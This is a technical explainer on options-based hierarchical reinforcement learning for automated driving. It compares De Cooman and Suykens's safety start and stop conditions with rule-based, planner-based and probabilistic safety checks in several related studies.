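q(s, o) ← q(s, o) + α · [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · max q(s′, o′) − q(s, o) ]

The maximum is over O(s′), the options that may start in s′. This update treats the whole option as one indivisible action.

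Intra-option learning updates the value at every time step while the option runs. Here r is the reward for a single step and s′ is the state immediately after it:

q(s, o) ← q(s, o) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, o′) − q(s, o) ]

The maximum is now over the extended availability set O(s′, o). If the option is still running, that set contains only o, so the maximum is q(s′, o). If the option has ended, the maximum is over all the options that may start.

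Suppose again that the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. In the next state, the current lane change has a value of 4, and the best option that could start there has a value of 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96 if the lane change continues, and 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94 if it ends in that state. The program must not use 6.94 while the lane change is still running, because the agent cannot yet switch to the better option.

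A 50-step lane change gives one update with the option-to-option method and 50 with the intra-option method. The 50 include updates for states halfway through the manoeuvre, where the car may be straddling two lanes. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) calls the two methods inter-option and intra-option.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998), in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, tested intra-option learning in a grid of four rooms. In one experiment, the agent made only random single-cell moves and never selected an option for walking to a hallway. It still learned the correct values of those options, because each move served as an example for every option that would have made the same move. An option-to-option method could have learned nothing about them. When the agent could select hallway options, intra-option learning was still faster than two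 option-to-option methods.

De Cooman and Suykens use only part of this advantage. Their program updates the active option at each step, but not other options that would have taken the same action. They suggest that updating those as well could speed up learning.

Sutton and colleagues proved that intra-option learning converges to the correct values if each option policy depends only on the current state and always selects the same action there, and if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof is for values stored in a table, and it doesn't directly cover the driving agent, which uses neural networks and never tries forbidden actions. Never trying forbidden actions is probably the smaller problem, because the agent doesn't need the value of an option it is never allowed to choose. De Cooman and Suykens report that learning worked well in experiments even though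 some option policies depended on more than the current state.

Intra-option learning is essential if two options are to run together. Suppose the ego vehicle starts to speed up and change lanes at the same time, with the speed option lasting one second and the lane change five. After one second, the master policy has to choose a new speed option while the lane change continues. An option-to-option update doesn't work here because it needs a single period from the start of a choice to its end, and the two options end at different times.

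An intra-option update covers only one time step, in which one option supplies a speed command and the other a lateral command. It doesn't matter when either option began or will end. A designer could instead start a new decision whenever either option ends, but the lane change would then no longer be the indivisible unit that option-to-option learning requires.

### Keeping exploration within the rules

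In De Cooman and Suykens's design, the agent picks a random available option with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the available option with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and four options are available, random exploration picks each one 2.5% of the time.

Exploration cannot interrupt a running option either, because the extended availability set contains only that option while it runs. A random decision to change lanes therefore leads to a complete lane change unless one of the stop conditions ends it.

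In the hybrid design, the agent also explores by adding random noise to its speed setting. The program keeps the noisy setting between −1 and 1 before rescaling it, so the resulting action always stays within the current bounds.

### Three ways to use the options

De Cooman and Suykens compare three architectures, which differ in how the master policy controls speed and lateral position:

| Architecture | What the master policy chooses | When it chooses |
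|---|---|---|
| Single options | One of six options, which controls both speed and position | When the current option ends |
| Combined options | One of four speed options and one of four lateral options | When either option ends, it replaces that one |
| Hybrid options | A continuous speed adjustment and one of four lateral options | The speed at every time step, the lateral option when the previous one ends |

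**Single options.** In this simplest architecture, the car can change its speed or its lane, but not both at once.

The agent combines one of four speed options (emergency, maintain, speed up or slow down) with one of four lateral options (emergency, maintain, change left or change right). The network estimates the value of each of the 16 possible pairs rather than of each option separately, so it can learn that speeding up is useful during a lane change to the left but not during one to the right.

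When only one of the two options ends, the program keeps the other fixed and looks for the best option to pair with it. For example, during a five-second lane change, the master policy could select five speed options of one second each. When both options end in the same time step, the master policy chooses a new pair.

*Multi-Option Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework With State Segmentation for Mixed On-Ramp Merging*, by Wen, Tan and colleagues (2025), also runs several options at the same time. Its simulated task is merging onto a highway, and each option receives different information about the traffic.

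**Hybrid options.** The agent chooses its speed from a continuous range, so it cannot compare the value of every choice. De Cooman and Suykens solve this with the parametrized deep Q-network (P-DQN). *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2018) developed the method for computer games in which a player might choose both a type of move and a continuous setting for it, such as a direction.

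The method uses two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the state and outputs a speed setting. The critic takes the state and that setting, and estimates the value of each lateral option. If the previous lateral option has ended, the program selects the available option with the highest estimated value. The program trains the actor to output speed settings that increase the critic's estimates.

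The original method allows a different continuous setting for each discrete choice, but the driving agent uses one speed setting for all lateral options. The actor learns to increase the sum of the critic's values for the available lateral options, so the setting is a compromise between them. The best speed for staying in the lane may not be the best for moving left. The compromise probably matters less once the lane change is under way, because the state includes the car's lateral position and the actor can respond to it.

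Delavari and colleagues describe a similar, earlier highway agent by Rudolf and colleagues that chose a continuous speed setting and a discrete lane change. Masks based on traffic rules ruled out some lane changes, such as those for overtaking on the right, but did not restrict the speed setting. The hybrid design also limits the speed, through its action bounds.

### The algorithm step by step

With single options, the program does the following at every time step while the car drives:

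1. It checks whether the active option has ended. If not, that option continues.
2. If the option has ended, the program finds the options that may start in the current state. It picks one at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value.
3. The option policy sends a command to the car's motion controllers.
4. The program observes the reward and the next state, and stores them in the replay buffer with the previous state and the active option.

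To learn from this experience, it repeats these steps:

1. It draws 64 stored time steps at random.
2. For each one, it checks whether the option had ended in the next state. If not, it keeps the same option for the target. Otherwise, it uses the main network to find the best option that could start there.
3. It obtains two estimates of that option's value from the two target networks, takes the lower one, multiplies it by 0.99 and adds the reward. The result is the target.
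4. It adjusts the two main networks towards the targets, and regularly moves the target networks slightly towards the main ones.

With combined options, the program checks separately whether the speed option and the lateral option have ended. With hybrid options, it also computes a new speed setting at every time step and trains the actor alongside the critics. In all three cases, training lasts for 300 episodes of at most 5,000 time steps, or up to 1.5 million in total.

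## What did the highway experiments show?

None of De Cooman and Suykens's four learned agents crashed, during or after training. This is weak evidence about how much safety the start and stop conditions add, because the agent that used continuous actions instead of options had action bounds based on the same braking criterion. The experiments do provide good evidence about comfort and learning. The agent with hybrid options earned the highest reward in training, and all the agents with options changed lanes more steadily than the one with continuous actions.

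### The simulated highway

The simulator is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiments. Its three-lane highway has straight and curved stretches. At the start of each episode, the program scatters other vehicles across the lanes and gives them different target speeds. In their 2022 paper on action bounds, De Cooman and colleagues add that the road is a closed circuit with a speed limit of 30 m/s.

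The vehicles follow the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one and calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle. The model leaves out tyre grip, so a simulated car cannot skid.

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen (2021), in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, used what appears to be the same simulator, with time steps of 0.1 seconds. With steps of that length, an episode of 5,000 steps lasts a little over eight minutes, and a training run of 300 episodes covers about 42 hours of simulated driving.

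### The other drivers

Some of the surrounding cars follow custom rules, while others use two standard traffic models, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for speed and MOBIL for lane changes. De Cooman and Suykens also compare their learned agents with a conservative IDM/MOBIL driver.

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

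acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)² ]

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable deceleration (the braking criterion uses the maximum deceleration instead). The desired gap s\* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a time T, and an extra amount when the car is catching up with the one ahead. On an empty road the last term of the first equation vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀.

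With s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the desired gap is 39.5 metres for a car travelling at 25 m/s behind another at the same speed. If the car is closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 84 metres. Both distances are far longer than the braking criterion requires.

The IDM also brakes harder than necessary in an emergency. If stopping before a stationary obstacle requires braking at twice the comfortable rate, the model brakes at four times the comfortable rate. Treiber and colleagues attribute the absence of collisions in the model to this behaviour.

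MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change") applies two tests, as described in *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*. A safety criterion rules out critical lane changes, and an incentive criterion weighs the driver's own advantage against the disadvantage to others. A "politeness factor" sets how much weight the disadvantage to others carries.

These models produce orderly traffic, which limits what crash counts can show about safety. The IDM drivers in the simulator don't get distracted, and they brake when someone cuts in front of them. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, point out that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions. Studying safety would require a model of how human perception and reaction fail, and they knew of no general one.

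### Driving with and without action bounds

The most direct evidence on safety comes from the 2022 paper, in which De Cooman and colleagues tested action bounds without options. They trained agents with continuous actions on the simulated highway. Two versions had action bounds and differed only in how the program rescaled the network's output. A third had no bounds and had to learn about danger from penalties in the reward. The team trained each version ten times from different random starting points and tested it on five episodes at a time throughout training.

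| | With action bounds | Without action bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes early in training | None | Many |
| Crashes after long training | None | Some |
| Steps until learning levelled off | About 200,000 | About 800,000 |

At 0.1 seconds per step, those learning times correspond to roughly 6 and 22 hours of driving. Even the best agents without bounds never performed as well as the agents with them. De Cooman and colleagues say agents with bounds learn faster because they only have to learn how to get through traffic efficiently, while agents without bounds also have to discover the rules of the road and how to avoid crashes.

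The versions shared a learning algorithm and a simulator, so this comparison isolates the effect of the bounds well. It supports the braking criterion as a safety rule, at least among these simulated drivers, but it does not involve initiation or termination sets.

The paper's two toy problems show that safety depends heavily on the quality of the bounds. In a moon-landing game, the bounds switched on the main engine when the craft fell too fast and the side engines when it tilted too far. With these bounds, the agent crashed or strayed from the landing zone much less often, but still did so sometimes because the bounds were rules of thumb that did not guarantee a safe landing.

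In the other problem, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while bounds pushed it away from the right-hand side. The agent mostly kept to the left, as intended, but earned slightly less reward because the quickest way up was sometimes on the right. On the highway, any such loss was smaller than the benefit.

### The four agents

In their 2025 experiments, De Cooman and Suykens kept the bounded continuous agent as the baseline and compared it with three agents, which used single, combined and hybrid options. They trained each agent ten times from different random starting points, and ran ten evaluation episodes at regular points in training.

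The strong baseline used TD3, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions, with an addition from the 2021 paper to make its driving smoother. In that paper, all five agents trained with plain TD3 learned to overtake a slow car, but three had target lane positions that oscillated rapidly. De Cooman and colleagues reduced the oscillation by adding a term to the actor's training loss that grows with the difference between successive actions. In full traffic, this worked better than a smoothness penalty in the reward, which made performance worse as its weight increased. For a fair comparison, the 2025 experiments applied the same smoothing to the hybrid agent's continuous speed setting.

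### How well the agents learned

The hybrid agent had the highest average reward and varied least across its ten training runs. Like the continuous agent, it levelled off after about 200,000 steps. The agent with single options learned much more slowly and may still have been improving when training ended after 1.5 million steps.

The options therefore did not speed up learning by themselves. The two agents that learned quickly controlled speed continuously, while the slow one had to choose speed changes of 2 m/s from the same list as its lane changes. The learning algorithms also differed, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most.

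The agents with options also needed more computing time, although De Cooman and Suykens expect that better code could reduce the difference:

| Agent | Computing time for training | Speed control | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous actions | Shortest | Continuous | Variable in length, often too abrupt |
| Single options | About 10% longer | Steps of 2 m/s, constant speed during lane changes | About 5 seconds |
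| Combined options | About 20% longer | Steps of 2 m/s, also during lane changes | About 5 seconds |
| Hybrid options | About 30% longer | Continuous | About 5 seconds |

### How well they drove

For the driving tests, De Cooman and Suykens chose the policy of each type with the highest average evaluation reward in the last third of training. Because the tests compare four individual policies, a small difference between two of them could be due to a lucky training run.

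In the first test, the ego vehicle had to overtake one slower car. The three agents with options changed lanes gradually, did not overshoot the new lane's centre and stayed better aligned within the lane. The continuous agent's lane change was less comfortable, even with the extra smoothing. But the agents with single or combined options changed speed in small jumps because of the fixed 2 m/s increments. The hybrid agent had the smoothest speed and position overall.

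The second test varied the traffic from very calm to denser than anything in training, with ten episodes for each condition. All four agents outperformed the IDM/MOBIL driver in every condition. That driver was fairly easy to beat, because it was deliberately conservative and had not been trained on the reward used for scoring.

The learned agents performed similarly. In dense traffic, the continuous and hybrid agents seemed to do slightly better than the other two, and they used the slower right-hand lane less. De Cooman and Suykens write in their abstract that hybrid options performed best under varying traffic conditions and outperformed the continuous baseline. The evidence that hybrid options did better is clearer in the training results than in the traffic tests.

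The steady lane changes are a firmer result, but a less surprising one. The designers wrote the lane-change policy to take about five seconds, and its lane changes took about that long. The continuous agent had no such rule. The test confirms that a designer can fix in advance how a manoeuvre is carried out and that the agent can still drive efficiently with it. It does not show that an agent learns better lane changes by using options.

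### What the record of options revealed

De Cooman and Suykens also recorded how much time each agent spent in each option. The agent with combined options could change speed and lane at once, and it changed speed about half the time during lane changes. Such a figure would be hard to produce for the continuous agent.

The records also showed a flaw in the agents' lateral control, a slight learned preference for the emergency option over the maintain option. The two options steer identically whenever both are available, so the reward does not favour either. De Cooman and Suykens suggest a small penalty for choosing the emergency option, but they left it out of the published experiments so that all the agents would have the same reward.

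The preference probably had little effect on the driving, but it makes the log harder to interpret. An "emergency" entry does not necessarily mean there was an emergency, so the share of time spent in that option is a poor measure of how often the other options failed the safety check.

### What the absence of crashes can prove

Each type of agent drove for about 417 hours over ten training runs of 1.5 million steps each, covering at most 45,000 kilometres at 30 m/s. As a rough statistical rule, no crashes in that distance is still compatible with a true rate of up to one crash per 15,000 kilometres, about what many motorists drive in a year. The calculation is crude because the agents kept changing as they learned. Still, it suggests that the experiments can rule out frequent crashes but not a crash rate that would be unacceptable on real roads.

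The continuous agent had action bounds but no start or stop conditions, and it had no crashes, so no other agent could have fewer. Even a much longer test of the same four agents would therefore not show what those conditions contribute.

The agents with options had the start condition, the stop condition and clipping all at once. De Cooman and Suykens did not report an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see what changes. (One exists for SHAIL, a different driving system that also filters its options for safety.) A suitable ablation would train the same agent in four versions:

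- with both conditions;
- with only the start condition;
- with only the stop condition;
- with neither.

It would also need to repeat all four without clipping, except in the emergency option, which depends on clipping. Otherwise, clipping might prevent crashes that the missing conditions would have allowed.

With clipping on, removing the stop condition might cause no crashes, but it could leave the ego vehicle stuck. Suppose the ego vehicle is starting a lane change when a fast car comes up behind it in the new lane. Clipping would hold the ego vehicle at the edge of the safe range. The lane-change option would keep running because the ego vehicle had not reached its target, and an agent with single options could not choose anything else until the fast car had passed. If this is right, the stop condition is useful mainly because it returns control to the master policy, a benefit that a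 crash count would not measure.

The ablation would therefore need finer measures than crashes, such as the smallest margin under the braking criterion, the time spent below Δx_safe, the number of lane changes that the safety check cut short, and how often only the emergency option was available. De Cooman and Suykens report that all the agents kept similar following distances, but not how often the safety check ended a manoeuvre. They mention aborted lane changes only for some smaller trials in which the agent itself could interrupt an option, and often did.

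## Who or what decides that a manoeuvre is unsafe?

The options framework does not specify how a designer should decide which states are safe. De Cooman and Suykens use the braking criterion, a formula for whether one car can stop behind another. Other researchers have used traffic rules written in logic, the results of a trajectory planner, or an estimated probability that the manoeuvre will be safe. Regulators have also begun to set conditions for automated lane changes.

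These tests differ mainly in their assumptions about the next few seconds of traffic. Collisions still occurred in experiments where the test did not account for those seconds or used too simple a prediction of them.

### Rules written in logic

An engineer can write start conditions as traffic rules. Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) did this in *WiseMove* for a simulated car crossing an intersection. Their public software has five options: keep lane, stop, wait, follow the vehicle ahead and change lane. Unlike De Cooman and Suykens, they trained the option policies as well as the master policy.

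They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Its operators include G (always), F (eventually), X (in the next state) and U (until). Their example of a precondition for changing lane is

G( not( in_intersection or in_stop_region ) )

The two names inside the brackets stand for true-or-false statements about the car's position. The inner bracket is true if the car is in either place, "not" reverses that, and G requires the result to hold in every state. So the car must be outside both places when it starts a lane change and must stay outside them until it finishes.

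Keeping the lane has no precondition, so the master policy can always choose it. De Cooman and Suykens instead make emergency braking the manoeuvre that is always available. This seems the better fallback, because a car can stay in its lane and still hit another car.

In the test, the ego vehicle had to stop at the stop region, cross the intersection and reach the far end of the road without breaking the speed limit. Up to six other vehicles were on the two roads. Lee and colleagues ran ten trials of 100 episodes each, first with the learned master policy alone and then with a tree search that looked ahead:

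| | Success | Rule violation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master policy alone | 89.7% | 4.24% | 4.41% |
| With tree search | 98.0% | 0.60% | 1.40% |

Some collisions still occurred with the preconditions alone because they mostly describe the current situation. The lane-change formula does not include other traffic, so a car can satisfy it even when a faster vehicle is right alongside. The example for the wait option depends on who has priority, but the other driver may not yield to a car that has it.

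WiseMove's stop conditions did not make up for this. An option ended when it succeeded, when the car broke a traffic rule or collided, or when time ran out. By the time a violation or collision ended an option, the whole episode had already failed, so ending the option mainly served to penalise the learner. De Cooman and Suykens end an option when a *predicted* state is unsafe, which gives the master policy a chance to choose something else.

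The rules were more useful as a training aid. Lee and colleagues trained each option policy for 100,000 steps with and without extra rules, such as one against getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The extra rules raised the success rate from 52.2% to 93.7% for the lane-change policy and from 0% to 93.8% for the wait policy. For the main experiment, they used the extra rules and trained the policies ten times as long, but some of the remaining collisions may have come from imperfect option policies.

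The tree search added the missing look-ahead by simulating many possible sequences of options from the current state, checking each against the rules and selecting the best next option it found. The table somewhat overstates its benefit, because all the tree-search trials started from a master policy that already succeeded 92% of the time, while the other trials used freshly trained policies that averaged 89.7%. The search therefore probably accounts for about six of the eight percentage points. The simulated traffic was also deterministic, which made it easier to predict than human drivers.

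*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the traffic separately for each action the ego vehicle might take, then tests a rule on each forecast. In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a fork at 5 m/s. A car in the left branch is travelling at the same speed. Another car, 5.5 metres ahead in the right branch, is travelling at only 2 m/s, and the ego vehicle would hit it in about 1.8 seconds. The rule requires any collision to be more than two seconds away, so only the left branch passes.

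The rule checker's verdict is close to what an initiation set needs, because it applies to a particular manoeuvre rather than to the whole scene. A single check takes well under a millisecond, so a program could repeat it at every time step. But the forecast assumes that each surrounding car has a constant acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues note that the verdicts hold only under that forecast. They tested the rule checker without a learning agent.

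Rules can also be easier to inspect than a formula. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the permitted actions on a three-lane highway as decision trees, which branch on the car's lane and its distance from other vehicles. In one case, the car has to move left while it still has room, because if it waits, it won't be able to overtake later. Computing the permitted actions for a car that could also change speed took less than 50 seconds.

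A designer can put the same kind of formula into the reward instead. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a formula that is true if, within 85 steps, the car settles in the right-hand lane for 15 steps. This seems a sensible way to express a lane preference, but for collisions it would have the same weakness as soft constraints, because the agent could trade safety for speed.

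### A planner that searches for a safe path

A trajectory planner tests a manoeuvre more directly, by trying to construct a safe path for it. Mirchevska and colleagues treat each gap between two vehicles in the same lane as an option. Their planner generates many trajectories up to six seconds long, assuming that the other cars hold their speed. It rejects those that break physical limits or leave too little time before a collision. The agent may choose a gap only if at least one safe trajectory reaches it.

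This check covers the whole manoeuvre, so it accounts for the distance a faster car behind gains during a lane change. De Cooman and Suykens's start condition leaves that distance out.

Once the agent has chosen a gap, the program checks every second whether the car can still reach it. If the gap has closed, the option ends and the agent chooses another. A second is a fairly long interval here, because an approaching car that is 10 m/s faster gains 10 metres between checks.

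The network scores the reachable gaps one at a time, using a description of each gap that includes its distance, speed, lane and length. It does this because the number of reachable gaps varies, so the agent cannot use a fixed list with some entries masked out. The network was trained on about 150 hours of simulated driving in which the agent chose gaps at random.

Mirchevska and colleagues compared this agent with four others in 80 traffic scenarios, with 10 to 80 surrounding vehicles:

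| Benchmark | How it drives | Average speed compared with the gap-choosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks any reachable gap | Much lower, the slowest of all |
| Greedy agent | Picks the gap with the fastest trajectory | Lower |
| SUMO driver | Follows the simulator's IDM-based rules | Lower, slightly behind the greedy agent |
| Discrete agent | Learns to keep its lane or move left or right | About the same |

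In ordinary traffic, choosing among gaps was no better than choosing among three plain actions, but only the gap-choosing agent solved both of two difficult scenes. In one, slow cars surrounded the ego vehicle, and it had to move into an equally slow middle lane before it could reach free road on the right. In the other, it had to brake to enter a gap in the middle lane.

The first scene also shows how a start condition can be too strict. The discrete agent's lane changes had to take three seconds, and no three-second lane change was safe at those speeds. A slower one would have been safe, but the agent had no such action, and a check can approve only the manoeuvres that a designer or planner supplies.

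These results are speeds, not collision rates. The agents also shared a planning mechanism, so the comparison measures how well each one chose among manoeuvres and provides little evidence about the safety of the gap check.

Other drivers might accelerate to close a gap, so it is optimistic to assume that they will hold their speed. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) describes a planner that assumes the worst case instead. The car has to merge into a lane by passing through a conflict zone, the stretch of road where its path crosses that of other vehicles. The planner assumes that the nearest car approaching the zone will accelerate at 4 m/s² until it reaches 15 m/s, and that the nearest car beyond the zone will brake at 4 m/s² to a standstill.

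Suppose a car is 40 metres from the zone and travelling at 10 m/s. It arrives in 4 seconds at constant speed, or in about 2.9 seconds in the worst case. The planner requires the ego vehicle to leave the zone half a second before the worst-case arrival, so the ego vehicle has about 2.4 seconds to get through.

If the planner finds a safe way to go first, the car goes. Otherwise it gives way, with a plan that always ends in a stop before the zone. The learned agent chooses only how the car gives way: by keeping its speed up in case a gap opens, slowing down early, or holding a steady speed until the situation is clearer. So the planner makes every decision that affects safety, and a poor choice by the agent can only make the trip slower or less comfortable.

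Kamran and colleagues report no collisions in any evaluation. The agents they compared against used the same safe planner, so the lack of collisions cannot be attributed to learning. Learning did improve the trade-off between speed and comfort. In traffic averaging 15 m/s, with 70% of drivers willing to yield, the learned agent finished in 9.7 seconds on average with a discomfort score of 1.1. An agent that always kept its speed up took 9.5 seconds but scored 28.9 for discomfort. A planner that minimised sudden changes in acceleration took 11.7 seconds and scored 2.2.

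A planner can also be part of a system that corrects a manoeuvre instead of ending it. In *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a learned policy sets the desired speeds and headings, and a controller tracks them. A separate filter then corrects potentially unsafe commands before they reach the car, much as clipping does in De Cooman and Suykens's design.

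### An estimated probability of safety

The checks so far either pass or fail a manoeuvre, so one that barely passes is as available as one with a wide safety margin. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) allows for degrees of safety. It is an imitation learner, so it learns from recordings of human drivers instead of a hand-written reward. A second network learns to distinguish the agent's driving from the recordings, and the agent earns more reward when the two are harder to tell apart.

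The method uses p_safe, an estimate of the probability that option o is safe in state s, in two places. The first is the termination condition, which gives the probability that a running option ends:

β(s) = 1 − p_safe(s, o)

The second is the choice of a new option. The agent has a learned preference ψ for each option, and the program multiplies it by the option's estimated safety:

π(o | s) ∝ p_safe(s, o) · ψ(o | s)

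The symbol ∝ means that the program scales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent's preferences are 50% for accelerating, 30% for holding its speed and 20% for braking hard, and the estimated safety of these options is 0.2, 0.9 and 1. The products are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.20. After scaling, the agent accelerates 18% of the time, holds its speed 47% of the time and brakes 35% of the time. An option with an estimated safety of zero can never start, and a low estimate makes an option less likely to start.

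The termination rule is more likely to stop an option the more often the program applies it. If p_safe stays at 0.9 and the program applies the rule ten times a second, the option has only a 35% chance of lasting one second and about a 0.5% chance of lasting five, so a lane change that is probably safe would almost never finish. A designer would need to adjust the rule to the length of the time step.

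This problem did not arise in the experiment, because Jamgochian and colleagues used a simple predictor whose output was always 0 or 1. It marked an option as unsafe if the ego vehicle would collide with another car, assuming that car kept its current velocity. Hard braking was always available. In practice, SHAIL therefore had a hard start condition, a hard stop condition and a braking fallback, the same structure as De Cooman and Suykens's design.

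The test used recordings of real traffic at a US roundabout, with more than 750 vehicle tracks. The agent took the place of one recorded driver and followed that driver's path, controlling only acceleration. Each option aimed to reach a certain speed at a certain time. The other cars replayed their recorded movements but braked if they were about to cause a collision themselves.

Jamgochian and colleagues trained each learned model five times. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, plus or minus two standard deviations. "Familiar" tests used the same recording as the training, and "new" tests used a different recording of the same roundabout.

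| Model | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAIL | 77.7 ± 3.1 | 64.4 ± 6.8 |
| SHAIL without safety layer or early termination | 53.0 ± 24.1 | 39.9 ± 8.6 |
| Imitation learning without options | 68.3 ± 4.8 | 51.6 ± 6.8 |
| Direct copying of recorded actions | 45.3 ± 3.0 | 40.4 ± 3.1 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 66.2 | 56.3 |

The first two rows are an ablation and provide the most direct evidence here that start and stop conditions help. Removing these conditions lowered performance by about 25 percentage points on both kinds of data. The result on new data is firmer, because on familiar data the version without the conditions varied so much between training runs that its range slightly overlaps with SHAIL's.

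The ablation removed both protections at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In the third row, where neither protection was present, the agent with options did worse than the agent without them. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this partly to the danger of committing to an acceleration for a while when nothing can end it. This suggests that the stop condition matters a good deal, but a run with only the start condition removed would be needed to tell.

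Even with both conditions, SHAIL collided in 22% of episodes on familiar data and 36% on new data. The constant-velocity prediction is a likely cause, since drivers at a roundabout keep changing speed and direction. The fallback was also weak, because the car could not steer around anything and braking hard does not help if it is already in another vehicle's path. Jamgochian and colleagues write that their safety layer makes it possible to guarantee that the car executes only safe actions, but such a guarantee would require a far better predictor than the one they tested.

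*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* describes a way to learn a better estimate. The method starts with a logic program that gives the probability that a single action is safe in the current state. The safety of a whole option is the expected product of those probabilities over all its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p₀ · p₁ · … · pₖ₋₁ ]

Small risks add up over a long manoeuvre. If each step is 99% safe, an option of 50 steps is only about 61% safe.

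Calculating the product in advance would require a model of how the environment behaves, so the program learns it from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

p · [ β + (1 − β) · P(safe | s′, o) ]

where p is the safety of the step just taken and β is the probability that the option ends in the next state s′. If p is 0.99, the option continues and the estimate for the next state is 0.8, then the target is 0.792. This has much the same form as intra-option learning, with safety in place of reward. The program then weights the agent's choices by the estimates, as SHAIL does.

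The experiments used a simulated city made of grid cells, where each option took the agent to the next intersection. On one map, the agent repeated its previous move 30% of the time regardless of the action it chose, like a car that cannot stop at once. On this map, the method led to 75% fewer safety violations than a shield that looked one step ahead, or 98% fewer if the safety estimates had been trained beforehand. On a larger map, it led to 87% fewer violations than the same kind of agent with unprotected options. The one-step shield also had few violations on the larger map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

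These results support judging whole manoeuvres rather than single actions, although they come from a grid with noise-free sensors, which is much simpler than a highway. The method also has no safety condition for stopping an option, which may start anywhere and runs until it reaches its intersection or the episode ends. Since the program has an estimate for every state along the way, a designer could combine this predictor with SHAIL's termination rule by ending an option when its estimate falls too low.

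### Learning where a manoeuvre works

Many programs that learn their own options omit the start condition. Klissarov and colleagues note that researchers often assume an option can start in any state. The alternative is for the program to learn from experience where each option works.

In *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues define the initiation set as the states from which an option is likely enough to reach its goal. Learning this set is straightforward if the option's policy is fixed. The program runs the option from many states, records whether it succeeds, and trains a classifier to predict the outcome.

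Judging whether a manoeuvre is unsafe becomes harder while the option policy is still improving. Failures from earlier in training make states look worse than they are now. Excluded states also tend to stay excluded, because the agent no longer practises there. A classifier that labels whole attempts as successes or failures also counts the good first half of an attempt as a failure if the attempt went wrong later.

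Bagaria and colleagues address the first and last of these problems by learning the current policy's probability of success step by step, as Q-learning learns values. In one version, this estimate also weights each old example in a classifier. If the option once failed in some state but now has an estimated 90% chance of success there, the old failure gets a weight of only 0.1. To stop the set from shrinking, they add a bonus that lets the agent start the option where it has had little practice or where its success rate is changing.

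Their methods learned larger and more accurate initiation sets than an ordinary classifier did in a grid world and on the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In simulated robot tasks, the program had to learn which of 250 starting positions allowed an arm to open a door, flip a lever or move a slide. On the lever and slide tasks, only the version with the weighted classifier consistently succeeded more than half the time.

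For driving, the main difficulty is that a manoeuvre can succeed without being safe. A lane change that forces another driver to brake hard still succeeds if the car ends up in the new lane. The label would therefore have to include the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre, or a similar measure. The bonus is also a problem because it encourages the agent to try a manoeuvre where it may well fail, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

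De Cooman and Suykens, however, write their option policies by hand, so old examples would stay valid as the agent learned. A plain classifier might be enough to learn which lane changes usually end early. It could supplement the braking criterion by ruling out manoeuvres that pass that check at the start but rarely finish.

Any learned condition would still be weak in rare situations. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) derives the preconditions of robot skills from a learned value function, and warns that the function's values are probably unreliable in states that did not occur in training. The method therefore uses these values only within the conditions that training covered. A driving agent would need a similar limit, and would use the fallback option outside it.

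Li, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition*, are also cautious about old experience. Their program looks for good starting positions for robot skills that no longer change. It uses records from earlier environments to choose which positions to try first, but confirms a position only through fresh trials in the new environment. The first success doesn't count towards confirmation because it might have been luck. If the program requires four successes in five further trials, it rejects the position after a second failure.

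They also test whether a starting position leaves the robot able to perform the *next* skill. A robot may open a drawer successfully but end up where it cannot reach inside. The equivalent in traffic is a lane change that ends safely but leaves only emergency braking available. Developers could not run such trials on a public road, so they would have to use simulation and accept its differences from real driving.

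### Conditions in vehicle regulations

Regulators set some start conditions before engineers design any checks. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page in an online archive of vehicle regulations, reports that in early 2022 a UN working party discussed adding provisions on lane changes and raising the maximum speed to 130 km/h. It also lists an earlier proposal that covered the preconditions for a lane change, its timing, how critical it may be for other traffic, and how far behind it the car must be able to detect vehicles.

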